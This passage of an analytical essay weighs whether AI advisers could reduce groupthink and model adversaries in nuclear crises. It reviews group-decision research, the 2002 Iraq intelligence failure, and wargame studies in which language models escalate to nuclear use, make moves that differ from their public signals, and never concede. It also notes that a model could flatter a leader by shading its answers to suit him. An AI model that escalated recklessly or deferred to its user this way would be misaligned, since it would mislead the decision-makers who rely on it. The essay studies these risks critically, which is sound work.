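Unlike historical case studies, experiments can vary one condition at a time. Esser reviews eleven of them. In one of the earliest, Matie Flowers had teams of undergraduates play school officials deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some teams were friends and others were strangers. She trained some leaders to push their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams whose leaders invited discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. It made no difference whether the members were friends.

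Later experiments mostly repeated this pattern. In several studies, groups with directive leaders raised fewer facts or solutions, and poor procedures did some harm. Cohesion had a weak effect, no effect or the opposite of the effect Janis expected. Carrie Leana found that members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, perhaps because it is harder to contradict strangers than friends. When Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994, they found no overall relation between cohesion and decision quality, though they saw signs of harm in large groups held together by personal liking.

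Marlene Turner and colleagues put some groups under threat by telling them that they would be videotaped and that a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups decided badly under this threat, as Janis would have predicted, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. Cohesive groups did better under threat if they had an excuse ready for a poor performance. A few years later, Turner and Anthony Pratkanis reviewed the wider literature in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998). They report that threat rarely had any effect in the laboratory, and that few experiments produced the bad decisions that are supposed to mark groupthink. They count fewer than two dozen empirical studies of the theory.

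The laboratory results for stress and cohesion are weak evidence about a real crisis, because the experiments used an embarrassing videotape in place of the prospect of nuclear war and students who had just met in place of a national security team. The result for leaders is more useful because it agrees with the historical studies, which have quite different weaknesses. It also suggests an easy remedy, since a president who wants to hear more options can keep his own preference to himself at first. Janis recommended this, along with inviting outside experts, splitting the group and holding a second meeting after a first agreement. To be worth its risks, an AI adviser has to do better than these measures or make them easier to carry out.

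### Objections to the theory

Aldag and Fuller think researchers accepted groupthink because it was appealing, and that the evidence never supported it as a whole. They knew of no study that had tested the full model, and none whose results had all agreed with it. Even the well-supported finding about leaders seems partly circular to them, because a group whose leader promotes his own view and discourages alternatives will almost by definition consider few alternatives.

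Aldag and Fuller's most serious objection is that Janis derived the theory mostly from fiascoes. Even if 80% of fiascoes involved strong pressure to agree, that would not link the pressure to failure unless successful decisions involved it less often, and researchers can't find that out by studying only failures. Janis did include two successes, but that is very few for a comparison. Pressure to agree also does no harm when the group settles on a correct view, and Aldag and Fuller note that some of it is normal and can be useful.

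Esser thinks it is too early to keep or discard the theory, and he would allow groupthink to be a syndrome identified by its overall pattern, even if some symptoms are missing. Aldag and Fuller reply that Janis rejected such a loose reading because he wanted to see practically all of the symptoms, as well as the conditions and the defects. The loose reading fits the evidence better, but with it, groupthink is easy to diagnose in any group that agreed and was wrong.

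In 1998 Roderick Kramer, who studies organizations, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis did not have. He concluded that the advisers' wish to preserve a close-knit group mattered less than Janis had believed, and that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson weighed their options mainly by the political consequences. Above all, they wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. Kennedy had to consider how it would look to cancel a plan against Castro that he had inherited from Dwight Eisenhower. If Kramer is right, an AI adviser that pointed out the military weaknesses of the Cuban landing might have changed little. A warning that a failed landing would hurt Kennedy politically would have been more likely to sway him.

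The social psychologist Robert Baron reviewed the research in 2005 and argued that the symptoms of groupthink are real but more common than Janis thought. In Baron's view, groups censor themselves, disparage outsiders and grow overconfident even without the cohesion, stress or domineering leader that Janis blamed. This would explain why laboratory studies keep finding some of the symptoms while the supposed causes make so little difference.

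If Baron is right that conformity is everywhere, it affects the staff officers who draft options as well as the people who choose between them, so an AI adviser could help in more places. But conformity would then be present in good and bad decisions alike, so it cannot explain the difference between them, and reducing it may not improve decisions much.

### Deference, ambition and division

A meeting in which nobody objects may have several explanations, which call for different kinds of help.

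Group members may sincerely believe in the plan. McCauley called this internalization and found it in four of the six groupthink decisions he studied. In that case nobody is hiding doubts, so urging people to speak up won't help. The group needs an argument or a fact that none of its members has, and an AI adviser can supply one only if its information or assumptions differ from theirs.

Alternatively, members may privately disagree with the leader and give way. McCauley found this in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution although the members privately agreed with it less. Paul 't Hart, a political scientist who studied the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, described "anticipatory compliance", in which aides did what they thought Ronald Reagan wanted. Bertram Raven found that loyalty to Nixon held his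 circle together during Watergate, although its members did not like one another. These findings, along with the consistent results for directive leaders, fit deference better than Janis's close and comfortable group.

Deference is a problem between each adviser and the leader, so what the leader hears, and when, matters most. An AI adviser could give him a list of objections before the meeting, while he is still undecided. But it would have to be less deferential than the people around him. A language model that infers the leader's preference from the wording of his questions and shades its answer to suit would only be one more deferential adviser.

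Ambitious officials may also keep quiet to protect their careers, even if they don't care about harmony or admire the leader. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it can raise unpopular points without that risk. It could also collect doubts from staff and pass them on anonymously, provided the staff trust that the doubts can't be traced back to them.

Accountability may also reduce groupthink. Marceline Kroon and colleagues had participants play prison administrators dealing with a riot, and told some of them that they would have to answer for their decisions. Esser reports that the accountable groups found agreement harder, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks, especially when members were accountable individually. An AI adviser could weaken this effect if officials expect to blame it afterwards.

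Groupthink is one way of avoiding disagreement, but a group can also have the opposite problem. The political scientists Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne use the word polythink for a group whose members hold so many conflicting views that they can't agree on a course, or can agree only on one too watered down to serve any purpose. This can happen when a group has no way to settle its disagreements. *Resolve, Accept or Avoid*, a study of group conflict in foreign policy, is based on the assumption that the way a group manages its disagreements affects the solution it reaches.

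An adviser that adds dissent would make polythink worse. A group with polythink needs help comparing its options, finding out which of its disagreements are about facts, and dropping proposals that nobody would carry out. Vold's ranked shortlist would suit it, while Chivvis and Kavanagh's challenger would suit a group that agrees too easily. Experiments with devil's advocates address whether assigned dissent, from a person or a machine, works at all.

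Someone therefore has to diagnose the group first, which is difficult from the outside. Esser notes the researcher Won-Woo Park's point that most symptoms of groupthink are private beliefs or private acts, so an observer can't readily see them and has to ask the members. An AI system that followed the discussion would have the same problem, because a silent doubter and a convinced supporter look alike in a transcript. It could, however, ask each official in private for an estimate and a main worry before the meeting. If the answers differed widely but the meeting was unanimous, that would be a sign of deference or self-censorship, although discussion may also have changed people's minds for good reasons. Similar answers would be consistent with either a shared error or sound judgement.

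### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* blamed groupthink. According to the summary reproduced by the Acronym Institute, committee staff reviewed over 45,000 documents and interviewed more than 200 people. The members agreed unanimously that the agencies had overstated most of the key judgements or lacked the raw intelligence to support them. They also agreed that a collective "group think" had led analysts, intelligence collectors and managers to presume that the weapons programmes were active and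 growing. The committee found this presumption so strong that the agencies did not use their own formal procedures for challenging assumptions.

Jervis, who reviewed the American and British inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) and returned to the case in a book on intelligence failures, rejected the groupthink label. Janis's theory is about small groups whose members meet often and care about one another's approval, but the estimate came from many analysts spread over several agencies, some of which were rivals. Jervis accepted that a shared view had taken hold and that conformity reinforced it, but he thought it took hold mainly because it was plausible. Saddam Hussein had possessed such weapons and had deceived inspectors about them, and it was hard to see why he would endure sanctions and risk an invasion if he had nothing left to hide. Jervis thought the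 analysts were far too certain, but that better analysis would probably have reached the same conclusion with less confidence.

The international pattern supports Jervis's view. Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, himself called Iraq "a global intelligence failure", according to PBS (2004). Officials in different countries could not all have been trying to please the same colleagues, but they shared some intelligence and the same history of Iraqi deception, which are enough to produce the same mistake. An AI system that learned from that record would probably have made it too.

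Jervis's account fits less well with what happened to those who disagreed. Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004) describes how Air Force intelligence disputed the claim that Iraq would use drones to attack American cities with biological agents, and how the CIA's analysts sidelined it because they considered themselves the experts on such weapons. The CIA also did not invite the Energy Department's nuclear specialists to examine aluminium tubes that its analysts thought were for enriching uranium. "We were trying to prove some things", one analyst told the Senate's investigators. The results resemble those of Janis's closed group, but rivalry between agencies explains them at least as well.

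Deference to the White House is another possible cause. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares the October estimate with earlier ones and finds that the change suggests, but doesn't prove, undue influence on the agencies. If analysts slanted their judgements toward a policy they knew the president favoured, an AI adviser working from their finished reports would have received slanted information. It would have needed the earlier estimates, the raw reports and the dissents to notice the change.

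In 2002, an AI adviser could have set the Energy Department's view of the tubes beside the CIA's and shown how many of the key judgements rested on what Iraq had done in the 1990s. This would have required no special insight into Saddam, and it would have addressed the overconfidence that both Jervis and the committee criticized.

Better intelligence might still have made no difference to the Iraq war. The committee attributed groupthink to the intelligence agencies, although the Los Angeles Times' *Groupthink Viewed as Culprit in Move to War* (2004) extended that finding to the process that led to the invasion. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the agencies' errors cannot account for the decision to invade. It cites a report that neither George W. Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, read the whole intelligence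 estimate at the time, and that the campaign to win public support for the war began before the agencies had written it.

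## Modelling the adversary's point of view

A good account of how things looked to Saddam Hussein in 2002 might have made American analysts less sure that he was hiding weapons. An AI adviser could have given them that account only if it represented his point of view better than the analysts did, which is the second premise of the case for AI advisers.

### Describing, predicting and feeling

Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to the adversary, without necessarily sharing or approving that view. Someone who does it well can describe the adversary's aims and fears in a way the adversary would recognize. But an adviser who correctly recognizes a leader's fear can still predict the wrong move, because a frightened leader may wait, negotiate or strike first. An adviser can also predict correctly without understanding the adversary, because a cautious government will usually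 do tomorrow what it did today.

Feeling what the adversary feels is another ability, and advisers may not need it. Historians, for example, can describe the fears of past leaders without sharing them.

Events eventually show whether an AI adviser's prediction was right, but checking its description of the adversary's point of view usually requires the adversary's private records, which governments often keep closed for decades. Historians still disagree, for example, about how frightened Moscow was in 1983.

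### Holmes and Wheeler's argument

Holmes and Wheeler claim that AI could help leaders empathize, mostly by describing the adversary's possible motives. They presented the claim at a conference in June 2024 as *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision-Making: A Complement, Not a Substitute* (2024). Their reasoning seems to be that fear or anger makes it hard for a threatened leader to consider that the other side may be frightened too. A machine has no such feelings, so it can keep listing several motives that would explain the same move, and the leader can use that list to do the empathizing himself. Scimex mentions this help with identifying multiple motives among the benefits the two scholars see.

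The argument that an unemotional AI would understand an adversary better assumes that emotion is the obstacle, and often it isn't. Robert McFarlane's mirror-imaging in 1984, which led him to dismiss Soviet fears, came from what he knew of American intentions and required no strong feeling. An unemotional system that had learned mostly from American accounts of those intentions could make the same mistake just as easily.

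Critics add that a lack of emotion may itself be a handicap. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the supposed strengths of AI that could become weaknesses in a crisis, because bargaining often requires leaders to put themselves in their opponents' position, grasp the non-material costs of war, and slow things down until people are calmer. The strongest version of this view, that nobody can recognize fear or trust without having felt them, probably goes too far when it comes to describing emotions, since language models learn from a great deal of writing by frightened people and can name fear as a motive when asked. The objection has more force when a model must judge how strong a leader's fear is and what it will make them do.

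### Thompson's advice in October 1962

The human benchmark for this work is Llewellyn Thompson, who had been the American ambassador in Moscow until the summer of 1962 and knew Khrushchev personally. On 27 October Kennedy had two messages from Khrushchev. In a private letter, Khrushchev suggested he could withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second message, which he made public, he also asked for American missiles to be removed from Turkey. Kennedy doubted he could get a settlement on the first terms. Thompson told him there was still a chance, because what mattered to Khrushchev was being able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion. Kennedy's reply took up the first message, and the next day Khrushchev announced the withdrawal and pointed to Kennedy's promise.

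Thompson was less clearly right about Turkey. He argued against trading the missiles there, partly because he thought a trade would leave the Soviets with a foothold in Cuba. Kennedy nevertheless had his brother tell Dobrynin in private that the United States would remove them. Historians disagree about how much the promise mattered, since Khrushchev seems to have been ready to retreat before he heard of it. If it did matter, Khrushchev needed a larger concession than Thompson thought.

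Thompson's success is one case, and people remember it because it came out well. Other advisers had their own theories of Khrushchev, and some of those would look wise today if the crisis had gone differently. Still, Thompson had an advantage that an AI adviser would struggle to match. He had spent hours talking with Khrushchev, and no public text records those conversations in full. Kennedy's staff could have given an AI the private letter, but not the personal knowledge Thompson used to judge which part of it to believe.

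### How a model comes to play an adversary

Developers usually begin with a role prompt, which tells the model whom to play. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the prompts used in a simulated nuclear crisis at King's College London. One of the two fictional leaders, Premier Beta, is an experienced party man of humble origins, unpredictable, pragmatic and worried about prestige, with a high tolerance for risk. He resembles Khrushchev, and Payne acknowledges drawing on the years from 1958 to 1962. The model playing the other side gets an intelligence assessment that describes Beta's tolerance for risk as "dangerously high". The person who writes the prompts has therefore already made many of the judgements about the adversary that an adviser is supposed to make.

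Role prompts change how models behave. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), researchers had a single model play all eight nations in each simulation, so the nations differed only in their written profiles. *Managing Escalation* describes a later comparison of seven models on 400 scenarios, in which the models acted most aggressively when they played the United States. This difference may reflect national and linguistic bias in the training text, and it doesn't show that the models portray countries accurately.

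A model's portrayal of voters is easier to check than its portrayal of a head of government. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes a simple procedure, which is to tell the model to be objective, give it a description of a person, ask it a multiple-choice question, and compare its answers with the results of American elections and opinion surveys. A foreign leader does not answer such surveys and may face only one or two nuclear crises in a lifetime.

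The next step is to give the model documents to read along with the prompt. Leo Keay writes in his RUSI article that he gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, with the aim of mapping how crises might develop. He also imposes a decision procedure that makes the model weigh escalation against restraint. He has applied this method to a war over Taiwan in 2030 and to a war between the United States and both China and Russia in 2035.

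The CIA spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Teams of CIA analysts have long used spies' reports and public information to write profiles of leaders and predict how they will behave, and the chatbot now helps with that work. The agency's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply the tool had gone into use, but the article doesn't explain how the agency built the chatbots or report how often their answers proved right. If the chatbots draw on the profiles that CIA analysts write, their answers partly reflect those analysts' existing views of the leader.

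Developers can also train a model further on examples of what a leader has said and done, so that it learns to imitate him. Speeches are plentiful and would probably teach it to sound like him. To predict what he would do in a nuclear crisis, it would need examples of his decisions under nuclear threat, and there may be none. Payne leaves open whether further training could change the habits his models acquired in their original training.

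Finally, researchers run the simulation many times because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Keay does this hundreds of times under varying conditions and studies the spread of outcomes. If, for example, 60 of 300 runs ended in nuclear use, the share would be 20%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points through chance alone. With 10,000 runs, the margin would fall below one point. But this margin applies only to how the model responds to that prompt. Even if it were very narrow, the figure for the real adversary could be 2% or 60%.

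Keay doesn't offer his results as predictions. In his runs, nuclear use usually begins when a side is about to lose the conventional war in the region, rather than when the state itself is collapsing. The strikes are mostly limited, and decisive victories are rare. He reports that human tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led him to the same conclusion about when nuclear use is most likely. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he included lessons from wargames in the model's input and used insights from human exercises to design the scenarios.

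### Payne's tournament

Payne's study gives the most complete published figures on how well models anticipate an opponent in a nuclear crisis. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The moves came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from -95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. He also built in accidents that sometimes pushed a nuclear-level move further up the ladder, and the opponent did not know that this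 was unintended.

The forecasts came out as follows.

| Model | Average miss | Opponents' moves compared with forecasts, on average | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points lower | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points higher | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points lower | 51% | 8% |

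In the main text, Payne reports the average forecast errors for the games without a deadline, but his appendix gives the same numbers for the whole tournament. The number of forecasts, about 650, is consistent with the appendix.

Payne calls the models generally accurate, which is generous. He treats a forecast within 50 points as exact, but the rungs of his ladder are unevenly spaced. A full-scale conventional assault scores 80, and an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" scores 125. A model that forecast the assault when its opponent instead made the nuclear announcement would count as exactly right, although a president would see a great difference. The accuracy table also has no baseline. Simply predicting that the opponent would repeat its last move might have done about as well, especially against GPT-5.2, which played steadily when there was no deadline.

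The largest errors mattered most. GPT-5.2 made serious underestimates in 11% of its roughly 280 forecasts, or about two for each side it played. Claude and Gemini made several of the worst errors in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike, which scores 850, and won. On the last turns of two other games, Gemini forecast moves scoring 100 and 350, but GPT-5.2 chose moves scoring 725 and 950, which accidents then raised to full nuclear war. Before one of these, Gemini had written that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might be cover for a real strike, but it still forecast restraint.

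GPT-5.2 had behaved with restraint for most of these games, and its opponents reasonably predicted that it would continue to do so. In September 1962, intelligence analysts made a similar inference from Khrushchev's caution.

Payne also looked for projection, where a model attributes its own way of reasoning to its opponent. In a human adviser this would be called mirror-imaging. His best example is GPT-5.2's reading of Claude. Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but it went beyond its signals in 70% of its middle-level moves and 60% of its high-level ones. GPT-5.2 put this down to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks that Claude exceeded its signals on purpose, and that GPT-5.2, which favoured consistency, did not consider this.

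Payne says that projection happened occasionally but gives examples rather than a count, so the paper doesn't show how common it was. GPT-5.2 tended to forecast too little aggression, which is consistent with projection because its own moves were restrained when it had no deadline. Payne suspects that this restraint comes from training in which human raters reward cautious answers, although he can't confirm this from outside the company. Projection may also have improved some scores, because in three of the games a model played itself and was therefore right to assume that its opponent thought as it did.

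Each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. Payne cites this in defence of his design, since it suggests that Cold War cues in the prompts did not dictate the outcome. In an AI adviser it would be a serious fault, because President Alpha was cautious and Premier Beta was a gambler, and a model that can represent an adversary should play them differently. The same crisis also went very differently depending on the model. In the scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear signal. A president who asked an AI adviser what Beta would do might get an answer that depended more on the choice of model than on Beta.

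GPT-5.2 also behaved differently under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because only certain scenarios had deadlines. Even so, a staff officer who added "the ultimatum expires on Sunday" to the prompt might turn a restrained simulated adversary into a reckless one.

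The paper reports that in 95% of the games both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, and that in 95% at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Each figure means 20 of the 21 games. The rates for the individual models are consistent with the second result: Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

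These results don't give the odds for a real crisis, and Payne calls the sample too small for firm statistics on everything he reports. The scenarios also gave the players strong reasons to escalate. In one, the prompt warned that backing down would set off a cascade of defections among allies, and territory decided who won. But one result bears directly on whether these models could stand in for an adversary. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for making concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender, whereas Khrushchev, on whom Premier Beta seems to be based, withdrew his missiles.

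Payne suggests that the models treated nuclear use so coolly because they do not feel the horror that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. His other explanation is that real leaders' restraint since 1945 may be more fragile than it looks and has not yet been tested hard enough. If the first explanation is right, the critics' objection to unemotional advice also applies to prediction, because an adviser that underestimates an adversary's fear of nuclear war will overestimate his willingness to start one.

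### Comparisons with real people

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by the wording of the scenario, and could not model meaningful differences in character between actors. The newer models Payne tested were better at telling actors apart, at least after watching an opponent for some turns. They rated Gemini's signals highly credible 21% of the time and those of the other two models about half the time, which matched how the three behaved. But they were judging other language models with visible records, and the developers have since replaced all three with newer systems.

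*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities. The students had played countries and organizations in four simulations, including a trade and security dispute between the United States and China and a quarrel over Greenland. The models got the same briefings and the same menus of three to six actions. They picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% of the time in the second, after events had moved on.

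Someone choosing at random from three to six actions would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, so by the second round the models were doing no better than guessing. The students were an imperfect benchmark, because American students playing China can't show what Beijing would do, and another group of students might have chosen differently. The reasons the models gave may be more informative. They relied heavily on stability, cooperation and managing risk, and Solopova and colleagues found little reasoning about opponents as adversaries. An adviser that explains everyone's conduct this way would be a poor guide to Khrushchev's gamble.

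A few researchers have compared models with actual leaders, usually by replaying the Cuban missile crisis. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), models playing the two sides proposed moves and estimated how good each ending would be, and a standard game-theory method then worked backwards from the endings to find the best path. In 60 runs, 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. *From Script to Stage* (2025) has agents for the United States and the Soviet Union play through the thirteen days of the crisis, and uses software to score how similar their actions are in meaning to the historical ones.

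Neither method can show much about foresight. Language models are trained on many accounts of how the crisis ended, and in *From Script to Stage* the user's opening request names the crisis. Models may therefore be repeating the known outcome when they settle it. Payne's leader, by contrast, was a fictional Khrushchev in a fictional dispute, and he never backed down.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of simulated bargaining over Greenland, compares its models' behaviour with a dataset of how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. A model is less likely to pass this test by remembering one famous case. But matching the average government would not show that a model can tell one leader from another, and a president worries about a particular leader.

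Experiments with people outside politics have the advantage of recording everyone's choices. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) tested eight predictors on 42 Chinese students who talked with an AI agent and then made decisions in short games. The predictors overestimated how often the students would do what they had said. The sample was small, the stakes were trivial, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. If predictors made the same mistake with heads of government, it would matter a good deal, since Soviet officials assured Washington in September 1962 that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive.

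### Why a convincing portrait may be wrong

A language model's account of a foreign leader will resemble what people have written about him, because the model generates text similar to what it learned from. The account will read equally smoothly whether or not those writers understood him, so readers can't use its fluency to judge its accuracy. With people, fluency is at least a weak clue, because someone who can talk in detail about Khrushchev has probably spent years studying him, whereas a model can produce similar detail about any leader in seconds.

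In his paper, Payne praises the models' readings of their opponents as perceptive and says that they emerged on their own. For example, GPT-5.2 attributed "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance" to Gemini's leader, Premier Beta. But the briefing on Beta had already called him erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. The description was accurate, since Gemini did go on to play erratically, but it is very weak evidence that GPT-5.2 had worked out its opponent, because it mostly repeats the briefing.

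People can produce convincing but wrong portraits of an adversary without AI, as Kent's imitation Kremlin staff did. A president who hears a chatbot speak in the first person as Xi Jinping may find it even harder to remember that he is listening to a theory about Xi.

A better test would be to have the system record forecasts of many small decisions by the real leader, such as whether he will answer an exercise with one of his own, recall an ambassador, or accept a proposed meeting. Specialists on that country would forecast the same events, and so would a simple rule that assumes no change. None of the studies described here makes that comparison. A government could build up a record within a few years that would show whether the model adds anything to what the specialists know. Almost all of that record would come from ordinary times, however, and a leader facing defeat or a deadline may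 behave quite differently. Gemini's forecasts of GPT-5.2 failed to allow for such a change.

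## Training data and the adversary's strategic culture

Payne invented Premier Beta, so the models' information about him came mostly from a prompt. A model that plays Xi Jinping or Kim Jong Un also draws on its training text about China or North Korea, much of which outsiders wrote. An AI adviser's description of Xi may therefore repeat what Western journalists and analysts already believed about him.

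### Strategic culture

Strategic culture is the set of beliefs and habits about force that scholars attribute to a state's leaders. Snyder (1977) developed the idea in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for the American research institute RAND. American strategists were then writing doctrines for a limited nuclear war, in which both sides would restrict their targets and weapons. Snyder in effect accused them of mirror-imaging, arguing that Soviet leaders might not hold back because the doctrines conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs.

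He warned that the evidence about Soviet doctrine was ambiguous and that even deeply rooted beliefs could change, though slowly. In a nuclear crisis, he added, the temptations and constraints of the situation might also affect what Soviet leaders did, whatever their doctrine.

Snyder counted habits of behaviour as part of a culture, and so did many scholars after him. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China, objected in 1995 that the theory could then explain anything. A scholar could cite a Russian tradition of striking hard and early if Moscow escalates, or a tradition of patience if it backs down. An article in Military Strategy Magazine also criticises Snyder's theory as vague and circular. The strategist Colin Gray replied to Johnston in 1999 that nobody can separate ideas from behaviour, because strategists always act within their culture. Gray may be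 right about how people think, but a president needs an account of the adversary that rules out some of its possible actions.

Language models are especially prone to the fault Johnston described, because they can write a fluent cultural explanation for whatever move the user asks about. A model will give an analyst reasons why Chinese tradition favours a blockade of Taiwan or reasons why it favours waiting, depending on which the analyst asks for.

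### Stereotypes and mirror-imaging

In slides for a talk on strategic culture, Johnston (2023) recommends the concept as a check on mirror-imaging but warns about the opposite mistake, "maximum difference imaging", in which an adviser stereotypes the other side and assumes it differs from his own in every way that matters. He thinks the United States and China may be especially prone to this. Americans often suppose that the Chinese excel at long-term strategy and deception, and Chinese often suppose that Americans want to dominate everyone. According to a summary of the talk by the research company NSI, he also said that any society probably has several strategic cultures.

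A stereotype can lead to the same wrong estimate as mirror-imaging. In the earlier example of the alert, ruling out fear raised the estimated chance of an attack from 17% to 46%. An AI adviser that describes Chinese leaders as patient planners who never panic would also rule out fear.

A stereotype may also do more harm, because it can make contrary evidence look like confirmation. An adviser who assumes that Beijing thinks as Washington does will probably take a conciliatory message at face value. One who assumes that the Chinese are masters of deception may see the same message as a trick, and become more suspicious the more generous the offer is. That could be disastrous at a moment like 27 October 1962, when Kennedy had to decide whether to believe that Khrushchev wanted a way out. A president may also trust a stereotype more than a plain guess, because it sounds like expertise on China.

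But leaders do differ, and an adviser that avoids stereotypes by treating every adversary as if it were American would repeat the mistake Snyder criticized. Ideally, it would claim a difference only when it has evidence for one, and would describe how the adversary's officials disagree with one another.

### How a national slant gets into a model

American models are pretrained mostly on English text, which covers some governments better than others. Indian and Pakistani officers and officials write a great deal about nuclear strategy in English, so a model can learn about their disagreements partly from their own words. Most English writing on Russian and Chinese strategy comes from outsiders, and there is little on North Korea besides state media, defectors' accounts and foreign analysis. Leaders in Beijing, Moscow and Pyongyang also don't publish their internal debates, which an AI adviser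 would most need in a crisis.

Developers then train the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies, a stage called post-training. The raters and the companies that instruct them have their own ideas about what a fair or responsible answer is.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) examined whether pre-training or post-training matters more for national bias. They compared models before and after post-training in seven families of small models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had strayed across its border. They then had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and order so that a model's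 preference for the first name listed would not look like national bias.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. All three Western models became less favourable to China. Three of the four Chinese models became more favourable, although only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. The fourth, Yi, became slightly less favourable.

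The result for Qwen is strong, but the evidence for a general pattern is weaker. If post-training pushed models in random directions, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also concede that the original training text may have given the models leanings that their test did not detect. And they asked the models who was in the right, not what Beijing would do, so a model could think China's conduct unjustified and still predict it well.

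### Advice to Washington and advice to Beijing

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, measured whether a model's advice depends on which country is asking. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which developed Defense Llama. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios, a hundred each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and left the countries' names blank. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, and its government must decide whether to accept the old border or send troops into the disputed area. Filling in different pairs of countries produced 66,473 questions, which the researchers gave to seven models.

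When the choice was between force and no force, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and the smallest of Meta's Llama models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The models also recommended intervening abroad less often to China and Russia, but recommended turning down cooperation more often. Some scenarios suited only certain countries, so Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis with scenarios common to all five and got mostly the same results. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a CSIS summary by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds that covers eight models, adds France to the countries that get more warlike advice.

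*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, by Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites this benchmark's finding that models act most aggressively when they play the United States. Jensen and colleagues had found the same for Britain. The models were advising a country, not playing its leader, so an American president might get more aggressive advice than the Chinese leader would get from the same model in the same situation. If the president's staff treated the model's advice to China as a forecast of what China would do, they would probably expect a milder opponent than if they relied on its advice to America.

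Elbaum and Panter's own experiment tested ways to make a model less aggressive. A small model, Mistral 7B, played all eight countries in a 14-day wargame, with ten runs for each version. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%, and instructing it to think about de-escalation before each move cut it by 57%. These are easy fixes for an adviser that recommends too much force. They don't help a model portray an adversary, because fifty words of instruction that calm a simulated Kim don't change how the real Kim would act.

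### Nuclear choices by state

The same researchers have since studied nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation and the rest about building nuclear weapons, limiting them or stopping their spread. Eight American and Chinese models answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, and threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers put each nuclear-armed state in the same situations and counted how often the models advised a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

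| State the model advised | Average of all eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
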